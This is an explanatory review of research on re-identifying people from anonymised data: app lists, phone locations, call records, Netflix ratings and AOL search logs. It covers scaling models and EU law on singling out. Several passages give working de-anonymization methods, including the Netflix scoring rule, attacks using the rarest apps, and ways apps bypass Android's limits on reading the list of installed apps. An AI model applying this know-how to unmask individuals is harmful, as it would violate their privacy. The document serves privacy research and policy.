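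The researchers drew 10,000 people at a time, took some apps from each person's list and checked whether anyone else in the dataset had used all of them. Four random apps singled out 21.8% of people, and each person's four apps with the fewest users singled out 91.2%. The complete list for the year was unique for 99.7% of people.

Four apps are much more likely to single someone out if the apps are rare. If 10% of people use each of four unrelated apps, roughly 350 of the 3.5 million will have all four by chance. If only one person in 1,000 uses each app, a second person will almost never have all four by chance. Most lists contain a few apps this rare, but a random draw of four often misses them.

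Sekara and colleagues call both attackers unrealistic. They treat the random draw as a baseline and the rarest apps as an upper bound. They also say that the 91.2% confirms the 2015 finding. But the earlier study did not select apps for rarity, so the methods differ and the similar percentages are a coincidence.

Their abstract describes the rarest-app attack as "a simple strategy based on public information", meaning the popularity of each app, which anyone can look up on Google Play, Android's app store. From this, an attacker can work out which of the target's apps are rare, but not which apps the target has. An attacker needs the complete list to be sure of knowing someone's four rarest apps, and the complete list works even better than those four. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (Sekara, Mones and Jonsson, 2018), a preliminary version of the study, suggests a more realistic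 use for download counts, which is to save computation. A company with complete lists could store four entries per person and still recognise most people in another dataset.

Random apps singled out a much larger share of people in Shanghai. Tu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Your Apps Give You Away*, analysed one week of mobile network traffic from 1.37 million people and matched it to 2,000 popular apps. Among people with more than ten apps, four random ones singled out 88%, and the four they used most singled out 76%. Leaving out people with short lists probably raised both figures. The researchers also ranked the four apps by how often the person used them, which gives an attacker more information than the names alone.

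The main reason, though, is probably that even popular apps had few users in these records. The 50th most popular app had 6,649 users, about 0.5% of the people. If four apps at that level were unrelated, the chance that anyone else in the data had all four would be less than 1 in 1,000. The data covered only mobile traffic, so app use over home wi-fi is missing, and someone who saw WeChat on a person's phone could not rely on finding it in that person's record.

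In the Shanghai data, the share of people singled out also depends on what the researcher draws and how precise the times are. When Tu and colleagues drew five random records of use instead of four random apps, with times accurate only to within a day, they singled out only about 13% of people. Most such records probably come from the few apps that a person opens constantly. With times accurate to five minutes, five records singled out 98%. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026) reports that the times at which people open apps are enough to re-identify a significant proportion of users, even without the apps' names.

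### Differences between countries

Sekara's team also compared countries, using one month of app lists from 20,000 people in each. Five random apps singled out 41.2% of people in Finland, the lowest share, and 66.5% in the United States, the highest. In samples this small, fewer people can share a combination, so these percentages are higher than those for the whole dataset.

The team tried to explain the countries' rankings with a regression on five variables, including the number of apps in use in each country, the median number per person and the level of internet adoption. The regression accounted for 78% of the variation. For randomly chosen apps, the best predictor was how unevenly popularity was distributed. In every country, the share of apps with popularity *p* falls roughly as *p*^(−β), and β ranged from 1.74 in Finland to 1.84 in the United States. A higher β means that a larger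 share of apps have very few users, so a random pick is more likely to be an unusual one.

For the rarest apps, the only informative variable was the median number of apps per person. The longer someone's list is, the more likely it is to include a few apps that hardly anyone else uses. Because the regression covered only 33 countries, either pattern could partly reflect something else, such as wealth, which the researchers left out because it is correlated with internet adoption.

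Knowing the target's country helps an attacker a little. In a mixed sample with equal numbers of users from each country, it raised the share of users singled out by five random apps by 8.4 percentage points. It made little difference when the attacker already had the complete list of the target's apps.

### Advertising libraries and other software on the phone

The 2015 study gives the example of an advertising company that knows some of a person's apps. Twitter had begun to collect lists of its users' installed apps to target advertisements. Suppose it gave these lists to an advertising company with the users' names removed. Many apps contain an advertising library, which is code that displays a company's advertisements and sends information back to the company. The company therefore already knows which apps on a person's phone contain its library. If only one of Twitter's lists includes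 all of those apps, the company has found that person's list and can see their other apps.

A company would know more of the apps on each phone if more apps included its library. *Are iPhones Really Better for Privacy?* (2021) found Google's advertising library in 61.7% of the Android apps it examined and Facebook's in 28.0%. At those rates, Google would know about 26 of the 42 apps on an average phone in the Carat data, and Facebook about 12. The 2021 study's comparison of summer with other months implies that ten random apps singled out about 61% of people outside the summer. A company with Facebook's reach could therefore probably single out most people without knowing their rarest apps, though it would single out fewer if the apps it knew were mostly popular ones. A company whose library was in 5% of apps would know only about two per phone and could single out few people.

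Software on the phone can also choose which apps to look for. Gulyás, Acs and Castelluccia studied this attack in *Near-Optimal Fingerprinting with Constraints* (2016), using the same 54,893 Carat users. The attacker already has a target's app list and wants to recognise the phone again. At each step, the method picks the app whose presence or absence rules out the most other users. An absent app can be as useful as an installed one, because someone who lacks a very popular app differs from most users.

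Apple had limited some iPhone apps to checking for 50 others. With that limit, the method needed only 2.3 checks per person on average, but it failed to single out 7.47% of users. This failure rate is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that 98.93% of complete lists were unique. If finding that an app is missing also counts, some check will always separate a unique list from any other, and nobody in the test needed all 50 checks. The failure rate would make sense if the program had in practice checked only for apps the target had, because it could then never separate a short list from a longer one that included all the same apps.

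An attacker can tailor the checks to each person only if they already have that person's list of apps. Gulyás and colleagues also tested a single set of 50 apps for everybody, and the answers were unique for more than 65% of users. A tracking company could use such a set to recognise phones without knowing anything about their owners beforehand.

The main results therefore apply to quite different attackers:

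| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Share singled out |
|---|---|---|
| The complete list | Software that can read the list, or a buyer of such data | 98.93% (Achara and colleagues), 99.7% (Sekara and colleagues) |
| The four rarest apps | Someone who has had the complete list | 91.2% (Sekara and colleagues) |
| The four most used apps, in order | A partner or close colleague | 76% (Tu and colleagues) |
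| Four random apps | Someone who has glanced at the phone a few times | 21.8% (Sekara and colleagues) |
| Whether each of 50 fixed apps is present | An app that may check for others | More than 65% (Gulyás and colleagues) |

The 95% has no row because it does not correspond to an attacker with a particular person in mind.

### Why app lists are so distinctive

The catalogue of 92,210 apps in the Carat data allows about 3 × 10^18 combinations of four, so most combinations on a long list will belong to nobody else. An attacker who has someone's complete list needs only a much smaller catalogue. In *Differentiating Smartphone Users by App Usage*, Welke, Andone and colleagues studied 46,726 people and found that 99.4% had a unique pattern of use among the 60 most popular apps. Sixty yes-or-no facts allow 2^60 patterns, which is more than 10^18. Across the 500 most popular apps, the average person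 differed from the most similar other user by about 26 apps.

Rare apps are most useful to an attacker who knows only a few of the apps on a user's phone. An app for one town's buses or one company's staff may narrow the search to a few hundred people, and a second rare app may narrow it to one.

Lists also change slowly enough for a company to recognise a phone again, although the difference between 23 apps in a month and 76 in a year shows that people keep trying and dropping apps. Deleting a browser's tracking cookies can prevent a website from recognising that browser. But an app that recognises the phone by its list can create the same cookie again, as Gulyás and his co-authors point out, and few people would delete their apps to avoid this.

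Finally, other software can read the list. In 2015, any Android app could read the full list without asking for permission. According to Google, Android 11 and later versions hide many of a phone's apps from other apps by default. Google's *Use of the broad package (App) visibility (QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES) permission* allows full access only for apps whose main purpose requires it, such as antivirus software, and forbids selling the list or sharing it for advertising.

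Apps can get around these restrictions. In March 2025 the blogger peabee examined 47 Indian apps and found that 31 used a setting that reveals nearly every app on the phone without the restricted permission (*Everyone knows all the apps on your phone*). One of the 31, a loan app, had also declared a list of 944 apps to check for. Gagel, Heider and Heid also found an unrestricted way to read the list of installed apps (*Permission Granted?*, 2026). They reported it to Google, which has intentionally left it open. Some of the 2,000 most popular apps on Google Play already use it.

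## How identification changes with more users and more time

Suppose the facts an attacker knows about a target fit one person in a million. In a dataset of 50,000 users, they have a 95% chance of fitting nobody else. In a service with 500 million users, they fit about 500 people, and an attacker who picks one at random is right 0.2% of the time. The app studies covered between about 47,000 and 3.6 million people, so their percentages do not apply directly to an assistant with hundreds of millions of users.

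In real data, some people's details are much rarer than others', and re-identification success usually falls more slowly than in this example. How much more slowly depends on the kind of data.

### Correctness as a count of anonymity sets

Take eight records that form four anonymity sets, with one, one, two and four records in them. Uniqueness is 2/8, or 25%. Correctness, which also counts lucky guesses within a set, is

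(1 + 1 + 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4) ÷ 8 = 4/8 = 50%.

A set of any size contributes exactly one expected correct match, so correctness is the number of sets divided by the number of records. If a ninth user joins with the same details as an existing set, there are still four sets, and correctness falls from 4/8 (50%) to 4/9 (44%). If the ninth user's details are new, it rises to 5/9 (56%). In a large population, the change in correctness depends on how often new users have a combination of details that nobody had before.

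### A model with two parameters

Rocher and colleagues describe this growth with a Pitman–Yor process, a statistical model that ecologists also use to estimate how many species a larger sample would contain. One way to picture it is to add people one at a time. If the first *n* people form *K* anonymity sets, the next person starts a new set with probability

(α + dK) ÷ (n + α)

and otherwise joins an existing one, most likely a large one. With α = 1 and *d* = 0.5, the ninth user in the example has a 3/9 chance of starting a new set. The value of *d* matters most in the long run, because correctness in a large population falls roughly as n^(d−1). With *d* = 0.9, a tenfold increase in users costs about a fifth of the correctness. With *d* = 0.5 it costs about two-thirds.

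The paper converts α and *d* into entropy and tail complexity, which are easier to interpret. Entropy is the average amount of information, in bits, that the attacker's facts carry. If all combinations were equally common, each extra bit would double their number. Tail complexity measures how much of the variety comes from very rare combinations. It is −1 when a fixed number of combinations are equally common, 0 when rare combinations run out quickly, and 1 when there is a heavy tail of them.

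A researcher with access to the data can estimate both parameters, entropy and tail complexity, from the sizes of the anonymity sets. A researcher with access only to published success rates needs at least two, measured with different numbers of candidates. A computer then searches for the parameter values whose curve best fits those rates, giving more weight to larger samples.

The paper gives the example of a method that identifies 99% of people among 100 candidates and 80% among 1,000. For 10,000 candidates, the model forecasts about 21%, far below the 61% that another 19-point drop would leave. The results would be almost the same if people were spread evenly over about 2,150 combinations, with 98%, 80% and 21% identified correctly at the three sizes. Most of those combinations are still free among 100 people, but nearly all are taken among 10,000, so almost every additional person shares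 one with someone else.

### How large the errors are

The researchers tested the model on 476 curves of success against population size. They fitted it to a small part of each dataset and compared the forecast with the true result for the whole. Eighteen of the curves came from lists of events or items: installed apps, online grocery orders and the times of phone calls. The typical errors for these, in percentage points, were:

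| Share of people used for the fit | Two-parameter model | Exponential curve | Polynomial curve | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32.6 | 30.2 | 39.5 | 34.5 |
| 1% | 10.4 | 25.3 | 39.3 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 12.4 | 9.2 | 21.5 |

The random guess is any value between zero and the last measured success rate. The model also did better than the simpler curves on fixed fields such as census data (an error of 5.1 points from a 10% sample) and on machine-learning methods such as face recognition (10.2 points). The supplement attributes the exponential curve to Achara and colleagues, but their formula used the square root of the number of users and the supplement's curve does not. The comparison therefore doesn't fairly test their work.

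Going from 50,000 users to 500 million is a 10,000-fold increase, ten times the largest increase in these tests. At that largest increase, from 0.1% of the people to all of them, the model was hardly better than a guess, partly because the samples were tiny. For app lists, 0.1% meant 55 phones, and the error was 31 points. For browser fingerprints, it meant 5,463 browsers, and the error was only 12 points, according to Rocher and colleagues. A forecast for a very large service is probably good enough to distinguish a method that would identify most users from one that would identify almost none, but its exact percentage is not very reliable.

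### Why "33 bits" misleads

Identifying everyone on Earth takes more than 33 bits of information, contrary to a popular rule. Although 33 bits give about 8.6 billion combinations (2^33), which is more than the number of people, some people would share a combination by chance even if all were equally common, as with birth dates in a ZIP code. For a world population of 7.53 billion, the formulas for an even spread give a uniqueness of 42% and a correctness of 67%.

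The rule works even less well when the spread is uneven. If half of all people share one combination and the other half are spread evenly over 2^64 others, the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 65 = 33 bits, the same as before. The attacker cannot tell the first half apart, while nearly everyone in the second half is unique, so correctness is about 50% both among 100 people and in the whole world. With the even spread, it is practically 100% among 100 people and 67% in the whole world. Because the entropy is the same in both cases, the model needs a second parameter, tail complexity. At 40 bits, Rocher and colleagues calculate a correctness for the world population of 99% when tail complexity is 0 and 45% when it is 1.

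### Forecasts for faces, browsers and writing style

The researchers used the model to forecast how four identification methods would perform in much larger populations. Google's FaceNet, a face recognition system that others had tested on a million photographs, would pick the right person out of 7.53 billion 62% of the time. Browser fingerprints, which combine settings such as time zone, screen size and installed fonts, would correctly identify 75% of 4 billion devices. The other two methods recognise authors by their writing style and phone users by their calls and texts. Both work well in small groups, but their success rates fall quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates.

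Tail complexity accounts for much of the difference. It is 1.0 for the faces and 0.68 for the browsers, but 0.43 for the phone users and 0.33 for writing style. The browser forecast also extrapolates more than 700-fold from 5.5 million fingerprints. It assumes that a fingerprint never changes, although a real one can change whenever its owner updates the browser or installs a font.

The writing-style forecast is out of date for a different reason. It relies on Saedi and Dras's results, which came from neural networks that predate current language models and were tested on at most 500 authors. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers used large language models to match people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links from the accounts. The method did not have to guess for every person. When 90% of its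 guesses were right, it identified 68.3% of the people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000.

That decline is far slower than the one forecast for writing style, probably because the models relied mainly on what people wrote about rather than how they wrote. The researchers extended the trend to about 45% among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million by fitting a straight line against the logarithm of the number of candidates. The same method gave 61% instead of 21% in the earlier example, so the estimate for 100 million in particular could be far off. The people in the test had also publicly linked their two accounts, and may have revealed more than someone who wants to stay anonymous would.

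Even when average correctness is low, many people can be re-identified. Correctness of 1% among 500 million users would mean five million correct matches. When tail complexity is above zero, the number of unique people grows with the population, even though their share shrinks.

### Larger collections of app lists

Achara and colleagues tried to predict the unicity of app lists in datasets larger than their own. They expected new users to bring fewer and fewer new apps, but to keep bringing new combinations of existing ones, so that unicity would level off somewhere above zero. They therefore chose the curve

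a × exp(−b√x) + c,

where *x* is the number of users and *c* is the level at which unicity settles. They fitted it to samples of up to about 37,000 users, and it predicted the results for samples of up to 54,000 with an average error of about one percentage point.

That forecast was for datasets at most one and a half times as large. For a harder test, the researchers took the phone records of a million people in a European city and treated the cell towers each person visited like a list of apps. When they fitted the curve to samples of up to 50,000 people, its predictions for larger samples were wrong by as much as 60 percentage points. With 75,000 people the average error was 13 points, and with 100,000 it was 5. They concluded that their 54,893 app lists were probably too few for a forecast about all Android users. The level *c* is also doubtful, because if the number of users kept growing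 and the number of apps did not, other people would eventually have the combinations that now belong to one person.

The Sony phone data allow a direct measurement over a wider range. In the preliminary version of their study, Sekara and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from their 3.5 million users:

| Users in the sample | Singled out by five random apps | Singled out by their five rarest apps |
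|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 45.9% | 96.6% |
| 2 million | 37.3% | 94.2% |
| 3.5 million | 32.1% | 92.7% |

They extrapolated only the figures for the rarest apps, and estimated that five such apps would single out 75–80% of people among 35 million, with high uncertainty. They concluded that a larger population does not help people hide. But in their own measurements, the share of people singled out by random apps fell by almost a third between one million and 3.5 million users. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 17% among 35 million and 9% among 350 million. By this rough estimate, most users would be hidden from an attacker who knows random apps.

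### Phone locations in a whole country

Uniqueness falls much less with more users in location data. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye used three months of phone records from a million people, with the hour and antenna of each record. Three known points were enough to single out 98% of people among 100,000 and 93% among a million. With four points, the figure was still 98% among a million.

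To estimate unicity in larger populations, the researchers simulated them. Their program gives each simulated person ten connected antennas and a number of phone records. It assigns each record an hour and one of the ten antennas, based on the daily rhythm of the real data and the way real people divide their time between a few favourite places. In a simulated population of 60 million, unicity was 93% with four points.

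The simulation probably makes people slightly too easy to single out. In it, four points single out 99% of 20 million people, but the measured figure for one million people was 98%, and adding people cannot make anyone easier to single out. The researchers also ran 63 versions of the simulation with different patterns of activity and movement. In these versions, four points singled out 88% of 20 million people on average, and the lowest result was 43%.

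They also calculated a minimum that does not depend on the simulation. They proved that unicity falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line that continues the last measured slope must lie below the true curve. With four points, this line drops by about 1.3 percentage points for every additional million people, reaching 73% at 20 million and 22% at 60 million. With five points, it is still at 87% at 60 million. The proof assumes that the added people come from the same population and move independently of one another. The four-point figure for 60 million people is quite uncertain, with a range from 22% to 93%, but an attacker who knows five points would almost certainly single out most people.

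These results contradict an estimate by the privacy researcher Khaled El Emam, who had put unicity at about 1% in a dataset of roughly 20 million people. His method assumes that everyone in the full population is either unique or has exactly one twin with an identical trace. Suppose 86% of people are unique in a sample of 200,000 from a population of one million. A person with a twin looks unique in the sample if the twin is missing from it, which has an 80% chance. If *u* is the share of people who are truly unique, then

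u + (1 − u) × 0.8 = 0.86,

which gives *u* = 30%. Farzanehfar and his co-authors had exactly this case in their data, with two known points, and measured about 70%. They also proved that the assumption about twins always produces the lowest possible estimate, so it is useful as a minimum but not as a forecast.

### Behaviour that drifts

Identification also becomes harder as time passes because the target's own behaviour changes, a problem that also affected the Mozilla browsing study. The review *Anonymization* distinguishes two kinds of attack on this basis. A matching attack needs outside knowledge that at least roughly agrees with the records. A profiling attack learns a person's habits from one period and looks for the same habits in another.

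Sekara and colleagues found that people's app lists change at a roughly constant rate from month to month. They also found that ten random apps singled out 11.2 percentage points more people in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, as people turned to apps for travel, weather and sport. These apps make a person easier to single out in summer, but the person's summer list is probably also less similar to their list in November. The study did not test whether lists from different months could be matched.

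Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, tested whether people could be identified from calls and texts recorded in a later period. They had 35 weeks of records from 43,606 customers of a mobile operator, showing who contacted whom, when, and for how long. The first 15 weeks served as the pseudonymised dataset. The attacker had one later week of a target's records. The target and all of the target's contacts had different codes in that week, so the attacker had to rely on patterns of behaviour.

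The researchers summarised each person's week in figures such as the number of contacts and the time between calls. A neural network then turned this summary into a profile, a list of numbers. They trained the network on groups of three profiles, two from the same person in different periods and one from somebody else. Training moved the same person's profiles closer together and the other person's further away. To find a target, they compared the target's profile for the later week with everyone's profile for the last week of the dataset, and chose the nearest.

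When the attacker also had the calls and texts of the target's contacts, the nearest profile was the right one for 52.4% of people after one week, and the right one was among the ten nearest for 77.2%. After 20 weeks, the nearest profile was still right for 24.3%, a loss of about 1.5 percentage points per week. When the attacker had only the target's own calls and texts, the success rate fell from 14.7% to 5.8% over the same period, which is still about 2,500 times better than chance. This second case is closer to an assistant's feature-level trace, which contains no network of contacts.

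Accuracy dipped in the 8th, 11th, 12th and 17th weeks, which all contained a national holiday. This supports the idea that unusual weeks are harder to match. An attacker can compensate by watching for longer. Creţu and colleagues matched each week of outside knowledge to a candidate and combined the matches by vote. With 16 weeks, this raised the success rate from 52.4% to 66.0%. Most of the gain came from the first eight weeks, because later weeks were further in time from the dataset and so less helpful.

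Some people were also consistently harder to identify than others. Over 20 weekly attempts, the attack identified 86.8% of people at least once. If everyone had had the same independent chance of being identified each week, almost everyone would have been identified at least once. People who made more calls and sent more texts were easier to identify, as were those who spread them more evenly over their contacts.

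Creţu's team reports that accuracy fell only slowly as the dataset grew. However, one of the four forecasts from the 2025 model is based on the team's phone data for direct contacts, and it shows success dropping quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people. The forecast describes this weaker direct-contact attack better, because among 43,606 people the attack already failed more than 85% of the time after a single week.

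The places people visit change less over time than their calling patterns. In *Expanding the attack surface*, Tournier and de Montjoye (2022) matched 500,000 phone users by location, using ten weeks of data as the dataset and the following five weeks as outside knowledge, and identified the right person 79% of the time. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.93 percentage points for each additional week between the two periods, which leaves about 71% after nine weeks. The longer observation period and the amount of data, about 50 records per person per week, both helped.

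But a profile does not always need that many records. Tournier and de Montjoye applied the same method to a year of online grocery orders from 85,000 customers, who ordered about once every two weeks. The method used what customers usually bought to match them between separate periods, and it was correct for 65% of them.

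## From a unique record to a named person

The matching studies made the attacker's task easy. Every target was in the dataset, the facts came from the target's own records, and the researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the correct matches. Someone trying to name the person behind a trace in a released log starts with none of these advantages.

An attacker can link a unique trace to a named person only if four other conditions hold. The target must be in the released data. The attacker's beliefs about the target must be true. The data must contain the same facts in a comparable form. For example, a colleague who remembers that someone used an assistant "after lunch" gains little if the log stores only dates. Finally, the attacker needs some way to confirm the match, because a wrong match can look like a right one.

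### What 95% unicity is worth to an attacker

Suppose a company releases the feature-level traces of one in ten of its users, and four known events single out 95% of the people in the release. A data broker has collected public posts in which 10,000 named users of the service mention when and how they used it. A manager wants to find one employee's trace, and knows it is in the release because the employee told colleagues she had agreed to be included. The percentages below are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

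| Condition | Broker with 10,000 targets | Manager with one target |
|---|---|---|
| The target is in the release | 10% | 100% |
| All four facts are true | 30% | 90% |
| The log records them in a comparable form | 50% | 90% |
| The four facts fit only one trace | 95% | 95% |
| The attacker can confirm the match | 60% | 90% |
| All of these together | 0.9% | 69% |

The broker names about 86 of the 10,000 people. Perfect unicity would raise that only to 90, because the other conditions rule out nearly everyone. The manager has the same release, with the same unicity, and will probably succeed. The manager's chances are also better than those in the table, because if the four facts fit no trace, the manager can drop a doubtful one or wait a week and observe another. The broker could hardly do that for 10,000 people.

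The broker's matches also show why confirmation matters. The broker has true and comparable facts about 1,500 people, of whom 150 are in the release. About 142 of those 150 match only their own trace. The other 1,350 people are not in the release, but about 68 of them will still fit a stranger's trace, because a unicity of 95% means that 5% of people share their four events with someone else in the data. If each of the 68 fits just one trace, almost a third of the broker's single matches are wrong, even before counting errors in the facts.

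### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers. It offered a million dollars for a better way to predict ratings. Netflix replaced each subscriber's name with a code but kept the date of every rating. It told contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify themselves in the data, because it had released only a small sample and altered some of it.

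Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found little sign that the released ratings had been altered. They obtained the full rating histories of some acquaintances and located two of them in the release. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one person, and 5 of 229 for the other.

In their main attack, the attacker knows only a few films that the target has rated, with rough ratings and dates. The attack gives every record in the release a score. Each known film that also appears in a record adds

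*w* × (exp(−|difference in stars| ÷ 1.5) + exp(−|difference in days| ÷ 30)).

(The paper omits the minus signs and absolute values from the exponents, but the method makes sense only with them.) The weight *w* is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.

The attacker's errors lower the true record's score but don't rule it out. An exact match on stars and date adds 2*w*, while a rating one star off and a date two weeks off add 1.14*w*. If the attacker is completely wrong about a film, the true record gets no points for it, but matches on other films can make up for that.

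The attack then accepts the best-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 and the best record scores 2.0. The attack reports a match if the second-best record scores 1.1, a gap of three standard deviations, but not if it scores 1.7, a gap of only one.

This rule partly makes up for the attacker's inability to confirm a match, and it also helps when the target is not in the release. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the attack again, it usually returned no match, correctly.

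The attack found 99% of records using eight known films, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days. Two films with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Without any dates, six correct films out of eight were enough for 84%, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated. This is a mild restriction, since 80% of subscribers had rated at least ten such films.

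These percentages still measure how often a record could be found, because the researchers took the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix data and added errors to it. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* cites the study as showing that close to 90% of people "could be re-identified", which confuses finding a record with naming its owner.

Narayanan and Shmatikov looked for names on IMDb, a website where people rate films publicly, often under their real names. The site's terms restricted automated collection, so they tested only a few dozen users. They matched two to Netflix records, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations. The gap was no more than two for nearly all the others. Neither person confirmed the match, but gaps that large are very unlikely to arise by chance.

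The researchers identified only two people out of a few dozen, but most of the others probably weren't in the data. Out of 48 Netflix subscribers, for example, only about six would be in a release that covered an eighth of customers. One of the two identified people had a full record that included ratings of political documentaries, religious films and films with gay themes. The researchers used these to draw conclusions about his politics and religion that they could not have drawn from his public ratings.

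The attack no longer needs a specially designed scoring rule. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-5 two inexact ratings for each target and a pool of 1,000 Netflix records. GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the 2008 method. The original release was about 480 times larger than this pool, so neither figure applies to the full data.

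### The AOL search logs

In August 2006, two months before the Netflix release, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 people for researchers to study. It replaced each username with a number that linked that person's searches over three months.

Reporters at the New York Times read the searches of user 4417749, who had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a nearby housing development and several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters used these searches to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow who lived in Lilburn. When they read some of the searches to her, she confirmed that they were hers. AOL had already withdrawn the file, but other people had copied it.

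Unlike Narayanan and Shmatikov, who looked for a particular person's record, the reporters started with a record and looked for its owner. This removed some of the attacker's difficulties. Every record in the file belonged to someone, so they didn't have to establish that their target was in the data. They also needed no prior knowledge of her, because they could work out where to look from her searches. Those searches only had to point to one person in Lilburn, so it mattered little whether they were unique among all AOL users.

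Ko and colleagues repeated the exercise with a language-model agent that could search the web. They removed histories in which users had identified themselves, for example by searching for their own names, and then chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or interests. In 10 cases the agent proposed an identity that the researchers could support with public evidence. They had chosen promising histories, so the result does not mean that an agent could name a quarter of AOL's users. Matching public evidence is also weaker proof than Arnold's own confirmation.

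### Recital 26 and the three tests of 2014

European law can treat data as personal even if no name is attached. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an "identified or identifiable" person, but not to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, an explanatory paragraph in its preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", taking into account cost, time and available technology. The recital treats pseudonymised data as information about an identifiable person if somebody could use additional information to attribute it to that person.

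In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European privacy regulators, turned a similar rule in the GDPR's predecessor into three tests for a dataset:

- **Singling out:** can anyone isolate the records that identify a person?
- **Linkability:** can anyone connect two records about the same person, in one dataset or across two?
- **Inference:** can anyone deduce a person's value in one field from other fields with significant probability?

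Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, point out that the Working Party gave the 95% unicity of phone locations as an example of singling out, although nobody had linked those traces to names. The Working Party also concluded that *k*-anonymity removes the risk of singling out. For differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result, it concluded only that singling out "may not" be a risk.

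### Singling out as a mathematical test

Cohen and Nissim examined these conclusions by giving singling out a precise definition. They call it isolation when a description fits exactly one record in the original dataset. A release cannot prevent isolation altogether, because an attacker can achieve it without seeing any data. In a dataset of 365 random people, the description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one person with probability

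365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%.

If a description fits a random person with probability *w*, the chance that it isolates someone among *n* people, by fitting exactly one of them, is *n* × *w* × (1 − *w*)^(n−1). For a description that fits one person in a million, the chance among 365 people is only 0.04%. If an attacker who has seen a release can isolate someone one time in ten with descriptions that rare, the release must have revealed something. Cohen and Nissim call this predicate singling out. They define a method as secure if seeing the release gives an attacker no significant advantage over guessing without it.

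They proved that typical *k*-anonymous methods fail this test. For example, suppose a hospital table with *k* equal to 5 has a group of five women with the same year of birth, ZIP code, hospital, month of admission and diagnosis. Very few people anywhere would fit that description. The attacker adds a condition about something the table hides, such as a birthday between 1 January and 14 March, which covers a fifth of the year. The chance that exactly one of the five women meets it is

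5 × (1/5) × (4/5)^4 ≈ 41%.

As groups get larger, the chance approaches 37% but never falls below it. Without the table, a guess at such a rare description would almost never isolate anyone. The proof assumes that the original data are varied enough and that the method produces very specific groups, as most methods do to keep the data useful.

Differential privacy passes the test, so Cohen and Nissim's conclusions are nearly the opposite of the Working Party's. In a 2021 law journal article, Altman, Cohen and colleagues made the legal case against the regulators' guidance. Passing is only a minimum requirement. A single exact count, such as the number of patients with diabetes, also passes, but an attacker who combines enough such counts can isolate a person.

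The proof shows that *k*-anonymity cannot guarantee protection against singling out in this formal sense, but not that anyone can name the women in the hospital table. The attacker cannot tell whether the birthday condition has isolated one of them. Even when it has, it isolates her in the hospital's original records, while her row in the released table still looks like the other four. Cohen and Nissim argue that isolation matters because it can be a first step towards linking a record to another source or treating someone differently.

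### Whose means count

A company that pseudonymises a log usually keeps the key that connects each code to an account. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether pseudonymised data are also personal for a recipient without the key. The case arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular.

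The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, with a random code on each and no names. Only the SRB had the key linking the codes to people. Some shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had not told them their comments would go to Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, argued that pseudonymised data remain personal for everyone as long as the key exists.

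The court rejected that argument. The comments were still personal data for the SRB because it had the key, but they might not be for Deloitte, provided that it could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify the people who wrote them in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other information. A means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, money and work.

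The court added that if a later recipient might reasonably be able to identify people, the data count as personal for that transfer and for whatever the later recipient does with them. A log can therefore be anonymous for one research group and become personal data when the group publishes it.

The SRB still lost on its duty to inform people. The court held that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, so it depends on whether the collector can identify the person. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the court interprets them the same way as the GDPR. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, applies the ruling to the contractors whom OpenAI pays to read and rate chats without usernames. On that reading, OpenAI must inform its users even if a contractor could not work out who wrote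 a prompt.

### The draft guidelines of 2026

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the Working Party's successor, has revised the three tests in light of the ruling. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) appeared as a draft in July and, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), will replace the 2014 opinion once final. Public comments are due by 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026).

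Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous if it meets three criteria. "No Record Isolation" requires that no combination of values is unique to one person. "No Linkage", as the law firm William Fry summarises it, requires that nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset. "No Inference" requires that nobody can draw a meaningful conclusion from the data that is specific to one person. A conclusion is meaningful if it could affect that person and does not follow from general knowledge.

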